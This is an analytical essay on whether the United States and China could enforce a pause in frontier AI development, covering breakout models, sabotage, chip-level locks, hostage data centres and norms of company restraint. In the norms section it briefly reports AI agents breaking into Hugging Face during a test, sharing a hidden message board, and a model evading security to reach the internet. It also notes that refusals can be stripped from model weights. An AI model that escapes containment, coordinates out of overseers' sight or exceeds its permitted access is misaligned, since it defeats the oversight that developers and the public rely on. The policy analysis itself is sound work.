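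The problem of the empty threat arises only if a government thinks that racing is very dangerous and breaking out alone is fairly safe. If it put the risk of each at 80 percent, a breakout would be worth 0.2 to it and it would not be tempted. But a government could easily persuade itself of both beliefs, reasoning that haste causes accidents and that it would have time to be careful once its rival had stopped.

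The value of strategic control matters as much as the danger. Gan values control at four times survival. If it were worth less than twice survival, a country would gain less by breaking out than by complying, and each would do best to pause whatever the other did. Between 2 and about 2.7 times survival, a country would still be tempted to break out, but control would be worth too little to make the threat to restart believable. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that control is worth less than racers suppose. He doubts that AI will enable a country to destroy a well-prepared nuclear rival's forces or block its missiles, and without that ability even a far richer and stronger state could not safely invade such a rival. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of being disarmed could be enough to start an attack.

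The country leading in AI might try to reduce what is at stake by promising not to use its advantage against its rival's sovereignty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models such signals as a way to avoid preventive war. The rival has to choose whether to attack while the leader is still gaining its advantage, but the leader has to keep its promise only afterwards. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described.

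It is hard to tell what either government believes. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing public statements by researchers, opinion polls, and the government safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. Part of that record has since been reversed. For example, they count President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

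The terms would depend on the less worried government's estimate of the risk of a lone breakout. If Washington put that risk at 30 percent and Beijing put it at 15 percent, the agreement would need a window of 8.8 months, the same as if both put it at 15 percent. Neither government has given an estimate, and one that was secretly planning a breakout would have good reason to sound alarmed.

### Deterrence by sabotage

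A country that discovers a breakout could attack the project instead of joining a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on the threat of such attacks instead of a treaty, but Gan's example suggests that sabotage could also support one. If sabotage reduced a discovered cheater's payoff from 1.0 to 0, a 22 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating, down from 32 percent. The necessary window would fall to 4.4 months, and the agreement could last until about month 30. These figures leave out any retaliation by the sabotaged country.

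Sabotage, like the treaty, depends on timely discovery. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says a stable balance of threats requires that each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it. The paper adds that governments could deliberately improve both abilities.

Critics doubt that either condition holds now. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions the first because satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show that the people inside have discovered a better way to train models. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the scheme assumes a stage of progress that rivals can recognize and interrupt before anyone builds a system smarter than people. Nobody has agreed on what that stage would be.

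In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the second condition because hacking or sabotage might not do enough damage to stop a project. They also expect deterrence to be temporary because better chips and algorithms will make dangerous projects easier to carry out. Gan's shrinking window is a more precise version of the same argument.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because of timing. A country that suffers a nuclear attack can retaliate from its submarines, so it can wait until it is sure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds no equivalent in an AI race, because a country that waits until its rival has won may have no effective reply. Saboteurs would therefore have to act early, on uncertain intelligence. Under the false-alarm assumptions above, more than half of their attacks would hit a rival that was doing nothing wrong.

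Great powers have also been reluctant to attack each other's weapons programmes. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against a strike on China's nuclear sites, though they expected a test soon. China exploded its first bomb a month later. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1964, but now has several hundred. Secret sabotage, which Iran's nuclear programme suffered for years, would carry less risk of war. But Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to trace, which weakens any threat to punish them, and a country that expects attacks will protect its projects or hide them, which would give other countries less warning.

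Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so they should make the threats clear and stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede part of this, since an unrestrained race also raises the risk of war and deterrence could buy time for safety research. These are fair arguments for preparing for sabotage but weak ones for relying on it. Treaty inspections would supply much of the information that saboteurs lack and give an innocent government a way to clear itself before anyone attacked.

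### Whether each government could bind its own firms

Gan treats each country as one actor, but private companies build most advanced AI. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, considers this a major difference from nuclear arms control, in which governments own the weapons they limit. He also contrasts the AI industry with the CFC industry, which the Montreal Protocol regulated. The CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time, while the stock-market value of the chipmaker Nvidia alone was about $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a year's sales and the second is a company's value. Scher roughly guesses that the AI industry is 30 times as large as the CFC industry was, which would still make it a much stronger lobby.

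These companies would survive a pause. They could keep selling their existing models, would save the cost of training new ones, and would know that their competitors had stopped too. But they would lose the growth that their investors have paid for, and in the United States they could fight for it in Congress and in the courts. Roussel and colleagues add that an American party facing an election every few years may choose what helps it win, even when patience would be better for the country.

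The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but its rules have mostly covered the services firms offer to the public and apply less to what they train in private. Local officials are another difficulty, because they gain from investment and growth, and many want a successful AI company in their own province. When Beijing began its campaign against smog in 2013, some local governments under-reported emissions to protect their factories, until the central government sent its own inspectors. The civil nuclear industry is a more encouraging precedent, since Chinese regulators work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

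If a company broke the pause on its own initiative, the other country could not easily tell whether the company's government had approved. The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with similar doubts through the Standing Consultative Commission, set up in 1972, where each could ask the other to explain suspicious activity. Such inquiries may take too long for an AI agreement. In Gan's example, a one-month delay between a discovery and the response makes the agreement end about four months sooner.

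Gan finds that a government can increase the total risk if it restrains its firms before any agreement, in order to prove that it can control them. In the simulations, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the danger from the leader's own systems from 75 to 65 percent. But because the leader slows down late in development, the follower catches up when the systems are most dangerous, and the total risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. If the leader alone instead pauses for a year and spends the time on safety research, the total risk falls to 29 percent.

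Vaynman and Volpe instead propose enlisting companies in a cartel of leading states and firms that would set common standards and offer members government contracts and access to profitable markets. The firms would then have a commercial reason to report cheating. But the cartel is meant to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, so its members could comply with every standard while training ever more capable models.

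## Whether an outside body or built-in technical locks could enforce an AI agreement

Nobody could force both the United States and China to keep an AI agreement. Each can veto action by the UN Security Council, and no other state is strong enough to punish either of them over something that country considers vital. An international agency could inspect their data centres and report what it found, but it could not stop a breach. If some body were given the power to enforce the agreement on both countries, something else would have to ensure that it did so.

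Some proposals would instead have the two powers jointly enforce limits on everyone else. Others rely on devices that make a breach difficult or automatically harm the side that commits it.

### Joint enforcement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The closest precedent for joint enforcement is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together during the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return they got access to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

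President Kennedy warned in 1963 that between fifteen and twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, since many members never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one. The superpowers also did much of the enforcement outside the treaty. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on it for protection, to stop work that could have led to weapons. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. Western governments put pressure on South Africa, which abandoned the test. It still built six bombs in secret, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

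The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked less well in other cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions with Russian and Chinese support, but joint enforcement later weakened because relations among the enforcing powers worsened. In 2024, when Russia was using North Korean shells in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

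The treaty also did little to restrain the enforcers. The Soviet Union roughly quadrupled its arsenal in the eighteen years after signing. A similar arrangement for AI could stop other countries from overtaking the United States and China during a pause, but it would not stop the two from racing each other. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore limits both countries as well, and those limits need to be upheld in some other way.

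In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote Plan A, compared an AI deal with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He sees two reasons why the leading powers should want an AI deal more than they wanted the treaty. Nuclear weapons are very unlikely to harm the country that owns them, whereas he thinks it more likely than not that AIs built under current conditions would turn on people. A president also could not easily become a dictator at home with nuclear weapons but might be able to with superintelligence. These are reasons for a leader to accept limits, but they don't make it easier to enforce limits on others.

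### Why the spread of AI would weaken joint enforcement

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to restrain it. For now, a few factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, and most AI computing power sits in a relatively small number of large data centres. The United States and China dominate both AI and world politics, so each could plausibly bring its allies into an agreement. If AI development spread to more countries, the two would have more governments to win over, and those governments would be harder to persuade if they became less closely aligned with either power. States that expect a ban might stockpile chips.

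AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of a top open model, the numbers that store what it has learned, take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. South Africa could show inspectors its records and account for its uranium, but there is no known way for a government that deleted a dangerous model to prove that no copies remain.

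Better algorithms could also quickly weaken the limits in MIRI's draft. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^24 operations today, the level above which the draft bans training. The computation needed would fall below 10^22 operations, the level under which the draft leaves training unrestricted, in a little over four years at the slower rate and little more than a year at the faster one. Barnett warns that the draft's restrictions on research would do far less to prevent this if AI systems could do the research themselves.

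He considers some of these losses much harder to reverse than others. A government that refuses inspections today can accept them later. Chips that have spread across many countries would be hard to collect, and nobody can recall an algorithmic discovery or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, keep chip production concentrated, and steer small buyers towards renting computing power remotely. The ratings are his own judgments, and he works at MIRI, whose draft treaty his paper builds on. Still, his recommendations would be a small burden compared with a halt.

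Keeping production concentrated, as he advises, would make the countries left out depend on whoever controls the chips, which gives them a reason to make their own. American export controls have already given China such a reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members civil nuclear technology partly to make dependence acceptable, and an AI agreement would probably need a similarly reliable promise of access.

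### Chips that enforce the limits

Some researchers want to build enforcement into AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips with an added security processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Governments could use such chips in two kinds of agreement. In a verification agreement, the chips provide proof of what they have computed, and governments respond if someone breaks the rules. In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a set size unless it passes certain safety checks. Changing the rules requires digital signatures from all or most participating governments.

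Ruleset agreements are stricter, but Aarne and Petrie think verification agreements would usually be more stable, because they give the first side to cheat a smaller head start. Under a verification agreement, the other side's chips are not locked, so it can respond as soon as it detects the breach. Under a ruleset agreement, the cheater may have spent years secretly finding a way around the locks, while its rival's chips are still locked. In Gan's model, even a short delay in restarting made the agreement end much sooner.

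Their model values an agreement at 1 for each side, and both losing a race and a catastrophe at 0. Let U be the value of winning a race, d the risk that the race ends in catastrophe, and w the chance that the first side to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Cheating does not pay as long as

U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

| Value of winning (U) | Risk of catastrophe (d) | The agreement holds if the cheater's chance of winning (w) is below |
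|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Rapid detection keeps w close to 50 percent, so a verification agreement could hold in all four cases. But if U is 2.5 and d is 10 percent, cheating is the better choice even without a head start. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, the agreement holds even when a cheater would be certain to win. Aarne and Petrie put this threshold at 1/U, or 67 percent when U is 1.5, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/U, or 33 percent, so the agreement is more stable than they claim.

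Aarne and Petrie accept that locked chips would be safer than verification alone if a side could gain a decisive advantage within hours of breaking the rules, because the other side's freedom to respond would then be of little use. They did not find this plausible in 2025. But Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that under Plan A a project that secretly used banned software techniques could have superintelligence within a week. If that is right, the case for verification alone is much weaker. Locked chips would also keep the world's AI computing power from all becoming available for forbidden work as soon as an agreement collapsed.

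Either kind of agreement depends on chips that both sides trust, although one side, or a company under its laws, may have made them. The two sides could design the security processor together, or each could make its own and have the chip shut down if the two processors give different results. Inspectors could also test a random sample of finished chips. If they test one in every thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored chips, but only about a 10 percent chance if there are 100. Sampling is therefore better at exposing plans for a secret training centre than at preventing the theft of a model, which might require tampering with only one device.

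A chip's owner can also attack it after delivery, so inspectors would have to keep checking chips in use. Physical tampering is slow, but a software flaw might unlock very many chips at once.

Whoever controls the rules could abuse them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules should expire after, say, three months, so that every chip has to install the latest version or stop working. A government that had secretly unlocked its own chips could then refuse to sign the next version and shut down everyone else's. Allowing a majority of governments to extend the old rules would prevent this, but if there were only three signatories, two could threaten to shut down the third's chips. Aarne and Petrie also suggest a minimum level of computing that no later rule could take away, though they expect it to be hard to build. A verification agreement is less open to this kind of abuse because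 nobody can use it to turn off a rival's chips.

### Data centres as hostages

Computing power would keep growing under Plan A, so Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, both sides would resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much as when they stopped. The plan therefore calls for destroying any data centres built after the deal began if the deal breaks down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the interview, describes two ways of doing this. Each country could hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or the Americans could build theirs in Mongolia and the Chinese theirs in Canada. Either side could then destroy the other's new data centres without bombing its territory.

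*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and ranks the collapse of the deal as a bigger danger than secret projects. The arrangement resembles medieval rulers' exchange of sons as hostages, but it does more than raise the penalty for cheating. Destroying the added chips after a breach would also restore some of the response window that Gan's two countries lose as their computing power grows. It would not restore all of it, because the cheater could use the chips until its rival noticed.

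These hostages would be hard to keep safely. A country that had secretly disabled the kill switches on its own data centres could trigger those on its rival's, giving it the advantage of Fearon's gunslinger who shoots first. It would also be hard to know whether a switch works. Inspectors can test one that cuts off the power, but the owner can turn the power back on. If the switch is instead meant to destroy the chips, inspectors cannot test it on those chips, and the owner might find a way to disconnect it.

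Putting the data centres in foreign countries creates other problems. Mongolia borders China and Canada borders the United States, so in a crisis each power might seize the other's chips instead of destroying them, and that chance would give it a reason to break the deal. The Mongolian and Canadian governments would also have to accept data centres that a great power had the right to destroy.

Destroying the new chips in hostage data centres would not restore the position before the deal if researchers had meanwhile learned how to train powerful models with far less computation. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A has no procedures for making joint decisions, so the two sides could destroy each other's computing power but would have no agreed way to settle a dispute. Such procedures matter because a false alarm could destroy years of investment on both sides. The plan's writers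 put the chance of something like the plan happening at between 5 and 20 percent.

### Promises made before a shift in power

Hostages and locked chips are meant to stop either side from gaining a decisive lead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if it seemed likely to gain one anyway. They call the worst outcome "trampling", in which the United States uses AI to threaten another country's survival. They doubt that AI would make this possible, but a rival that expected to be trampled might attack first.

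They identify two obstacles to a believable promise of restraint. The power-shift problem is that the promise has to hold after the United States has become much stronger. A fine or a loss of trade that looks severe today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had multiplied, and other states might no longer be able to punish it at all. The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change, because new leaders take office or overwhelming power changes what the existing leaders want, so even a rival that trusted the current president would have reason to worry.

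In their model, a rival decides whether to start a preventive war against a restrained American government that might turn aggressive. The rival would lose c by fighting and V by being trampled, so it holds back only if the probability that the government turns aggressive is at most c/V. If those losses are 20 and 100, it will accept a risk of up to 20 percent. If the government had a 5 percent chance of turning aggressive each year, the cumulative risk would pass 20 percent in the fifth year.

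Uncertainty about AI makes the rival easier to reassure. If the rival sees only a 40 percent chance that the United States will gain the advantage, it can accept a 50 percent chance that an American government would abuse that advantage. Patell and Guest add that the rival might need reassurance only until it expected to catch up.

They examine four kinds of costly signal, meaning actions that make a promise more believable because they cost something.

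| When the United States pays | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | The penalty must exceed what an aggressive government would gain |
| Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI systems respect sovereignty | An aggressive government would pay too, to avoid being attacked early |
| Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | Same as above |
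| Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Chips that a foreign country holds as a deposit | The United States might take the chips back by force, or no longer need them |

The deposit is the most promising of these, because it creates a material penalty. The United States could put a large number of chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. It would never need to withdraw them, so there would be no date after which it could safely break its promise. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent this, the United States would have to strike the rival and the host at the same time. But nobody knows how large the deposit would have to be, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept one today.

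They also propose near-term measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike and closing loopholes that let presidents delay reporting covert action. These measures are weak on their own, and a later Congress could repeal them. Their main value is that they would make it harder for a president to act alone and in secret.

### Removing the option to exploit an advantage

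Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a measure that makes it difficult or impossible to trample a rival. Such a guarantee would avoid both the power-shift and type-shift problems because it doesn't depend on the size of a penalty or the intentions of a future president. The United States could build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to trample a rival, such as designing new weapons, or systems that refuse to use those abilities even when the government asks.

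*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes AI agents that carry out a government's instructions but refuse any that would break a particular treaty. Two states could agree, for example, that their agents would not attack each other's critical infrastructure or support a coup. If the agents reliably refused, neither state would need to monitor so closely how the other used them. Companies already train models to follow written rules of conduct, and Scale AI has marketed a military model trained partly on the laws of war.

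The government that wants the agents, or a company working for it, would install the treaty's rules in them, so a rival government would have to trust the other side's engineers. Patell and Guest note that users can still get models to do things the developers have forbidden, and that anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply. The rival would have to verify that the known systems follow the treaty and that no secret ones exist. Ruling out secret systems could require chip tracking of the kind MIRI proposes.

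An AI system that obeys the treaty rules might still produce scientific results that people could later turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the rules. Developers could try to make each system refuse to help build such a successor. But then people might be unable to correct a badly written rule, and many researchers consider the ability to change an AI system's goals essential to safety. Whoever wrote the first rules could also use the same technique to entrench their own interests indefinitely.

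Restrictions on weapons might be easier to check. Patell and Guest discuss active shields, weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. These would need to make up a large part of the arsenal, and their sensors would have to be ones that neither side could fool. But each state would want to be able to fool the sensors, so it would have reason to argue for tests it could secretly beat. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its location. The United States already puts coded locks on nuclear weapons, but these stop individuals from firing them without authorization and don't restrain the government, which holds the codes.

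A system could also punish a first strike automatically, for instance by cutting power to the attacker's military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned a month later. Russia and China, which could not veto their return, declared the move invalid. A device that cut off power would not need their cooperation, but it would also respond automatically to forged evidence of an attack.

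## Whether restraint in AI development could become a norm

Locks, deposits and hostages would matter less if the people who build AI came to believe that nobody should build some systems. Judging by earlier norms, this would require a clear line, a way for others to see when someone crosses it, shame for those who do, and people whose job is to uphold it. AI developers have begun to supply some of these, mostly in weak form.

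### Where the line would be

Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses an obvious line, but AI systems improve by degrees. MIRI's draft treaty limits the number of training operations, but better algorithms would gradually weaken that limit.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to rule out full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. This rule seems suited to becoming a taboo because it describes the danger itself and most people could understand it, but it is hard to say at what point AI stops helping people develop models and starts replacing them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, places full recursive self-improvement at the far end of a spectrum that includes things AI companies have done for years, such as using AI to write code that filters training data. In November METR, a non-profit that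 evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei therefore proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable model to improve later ones, except for safety work.

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company's preferred measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. A perplexity score is precise, but no particular score marks a moral boundary, and OpenAI expects the limits to change as safety methods improve. Amodei also wants capability thresholds but suggests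 no values for them, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out.

An arbitrary number can still work as a rule. The Coast Guard officials who brought the Haitian boat ashore upheld a twelve-mile limit because it was already in their procedures. A numerical limit in an AI agreement could likewise give a company's compliance staff something to apply, but the public would have little reason to be angry when a company exceeded it.

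### Whether others could see a violation

Everyone would know about a nuclear attack, but training a model leaves few signs that outsiders can see, and even the company training it may miss something important. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found out only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

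Outsiders also cannot check whether a company has kept a promise to slow down. In November Anthropic said it had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. It still concludes that Anthropic moved something, because the company also disclosed a delay in the documents for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

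Outside evaluators could make such claims easier to check. In September Amodei proposed that companies give evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and OpenAI followed. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR and three other organizations that let them see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models when an evaluation requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

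thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes these arrangements but judges that the companies have not given the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between openness and security in arms control. It would be sharper between the United States and China, and so far the evaluators are working only with American companies.

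### Who would be ashamed, and who would object

Losing control of an AI system already carries some stigma. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Amodei took care to say that no security incident had prompted Anthropic's delay in model training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

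Building more powerful systems carries much less stigma. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. OpenAI considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and the American government has encouraged the companies to press ahead. It is hard to make people ashamed of work that their government and employer regard as a duty.

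Employees offer better evidence that a norm might be forming. In July more than 1,100 of them signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for preparations in case AI development had to slow down. Amodei says good practice can also spread through hiring. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This resembles the cascade that Finnemore and Sikkink describe among states. Thezvi replies that candidates may cite a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He adds that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic pushes its rivals to race as well.

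Employees also disagree about the goal. Lotz reports that some at Anthropic have come to think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei has rejected the idea and disputed the reporting.

The White House accord that President Trump and six American companies signed on 29 September could create jobs for people who would defend a norm of restraint. Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

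The companies have since agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The new staff could become like the government lawyers in Koh's account, who stop a breach because that is their job. But each company will choose its own staff and write its own standards, and such people can also approve a breach, as Justice Department lawyers did in their 2002 advice on torture. AI researchers also don't need a licence, whereas doctors absorb their profession's values before a hospital hires them and can lose their licence for violating them.

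### Whether companies held back when it was costly

A company that has internalized restraint would keep to it even when it could gain from abandoning it without being punished. Companies' record in 2026 is mixed.

In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) quotes the company's statement in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic would slow down only if its rivals did the same, and techtrenches.dev called this a pledge that it would never have to keep, because one rival would always refuse. Anthropic changed its policy openly, as the countries leaving the land-mine treaty did, but it withdrew its earlier pledge because competitors might overtake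 it, so keeping that pledge had not become a habit.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after a model got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. The company says the pause came at a real competitive cost. But a company in that position has reasons to stop besides a norm, including lawsuits and the risk of a worse incident, so the pause is weak evidence that a norm exists.

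Anthropic came closer to passing the test when it held back a model called Mythos from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he also calls the six-week delay in November "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

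The November delay may have cost Anthropic little. The company released updated models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7 percent on the morning it announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the announcement may not explain the rise, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss.

The delay may also have done little for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which wants a full pause in AI research followed by negotiations with China, so he has reason to find smaller steps inadequate. But he and Amodei may both be right, since six weeks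 can matter a lot to a company's position in a race without giving the world much more time.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period, shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to impose on every leading company.

| Waiting period, if applied throughout | Estimated delay to full automation of AI research | Estimated delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
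| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are Lifland's median estimates, and he says they are highly uncertain. The difference between the two periods suggests how much more Anthropic would do if its rivals had to do the same. OpenAI similarly wants shared standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. Such conditional restraint is sensible in an assurance game, but a party that had internalized the rule would comply whatever others did. Amodei does not claim that Anthropic has internalized it. He presents Anthropic's measures as experiments and says self-regulation is not enough, because one careless company could endanger the public.

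AI companies have accepted some losses for the sake of caution. But there is no clear case in which one of them set a rule in advance and then kept it when breaking it would have benefited the company.

### A pause that ends and a taboo that does not

Even if the companies became more consistent, a temporary pause would be hard to turn into a norm. A taboo works partly because people stop asking whether to break it, while the parties to a pause have to keep asking whether to end it. Supporters of a pause also have to say that the forbidden activity will be acceptable later, so someone who breaks the pause can claim only to have started early, whereas breaking a taboo is shameful.

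Temporary restraint can work without a taboo. In July 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced it with safety rules in February 1975. But it lasted only seven months, and no company yet had billions of dollars at stake.

The parties to an AI agreement would need some way to decide when its limits should end, and arms control offers little help. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear weapons, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them states when its purpose would be met and the whole treaty could end. They mainly set out what happens if a member wants to leave early. This omission matters less for a ban on biological weapons, which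 nobody expects to become safe, than for limits on AI training that most supporters intend to lift one day.

Finke rates several ways of ending or relaxing a limit on the computation used to train AI.

| What would end or relax the limit | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the limit is permanent | Medium | High | Low | Low |
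| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member's withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

He gives most weight to tracking the real risk, which favours progress in safety and preparedness, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress. Finke describes how one company tested its safeguards by paying testers, who spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system. None succeeded on all ten test questions, but several people did within five days of the company opening the challenge to the public. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

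Finke therefore recommends an agreement that lasts five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to build one. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

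The plan has some of the weaknesses Finke finds in fixed terms. Companies that expect the limits to expire will prepare to resume, and lobbyists will know which date to aim for. Since the agreement ends unless its members agree to continue, the government least worried about AI could end it by refusing every proposal. Five years is also much longer than the roughly 19-month pause in Gan's main example. And Finke assumes the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, so his agreement needs a stigma that an expiry date weakens.

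A norm can still form under an agreement that has a fixed term or lets members leave. The Non-Proliferation Treaty began with a fixed term and later became permanent. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can withdraw with three months' notice, and none has done so, though the Soviet Union violated the treaty while remaining a member.

Governments could also combine a temporary limit on computing power with a permanent ban on something narrower. Finke suggests that a ban on particular abilities, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself without human help, might never need relaxing because it would target the danger directly. But he warns that nobody has a definition of such abilities that would withstand determined attempts to get around it.

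OpenAI has come close to proposing a permanent rule. In its November essay, according to Free Press Journal, the company says it would give up superintelligence if the alternative were people losing control of their future, and it wants every leading laboratory to promise the same. Such a rule needs no end date, and breaking it could easily be made shameful. However, it forbids an outcome instead of a specific act, so a company might not know it had broken the rule until it was too late to fix the mistake.
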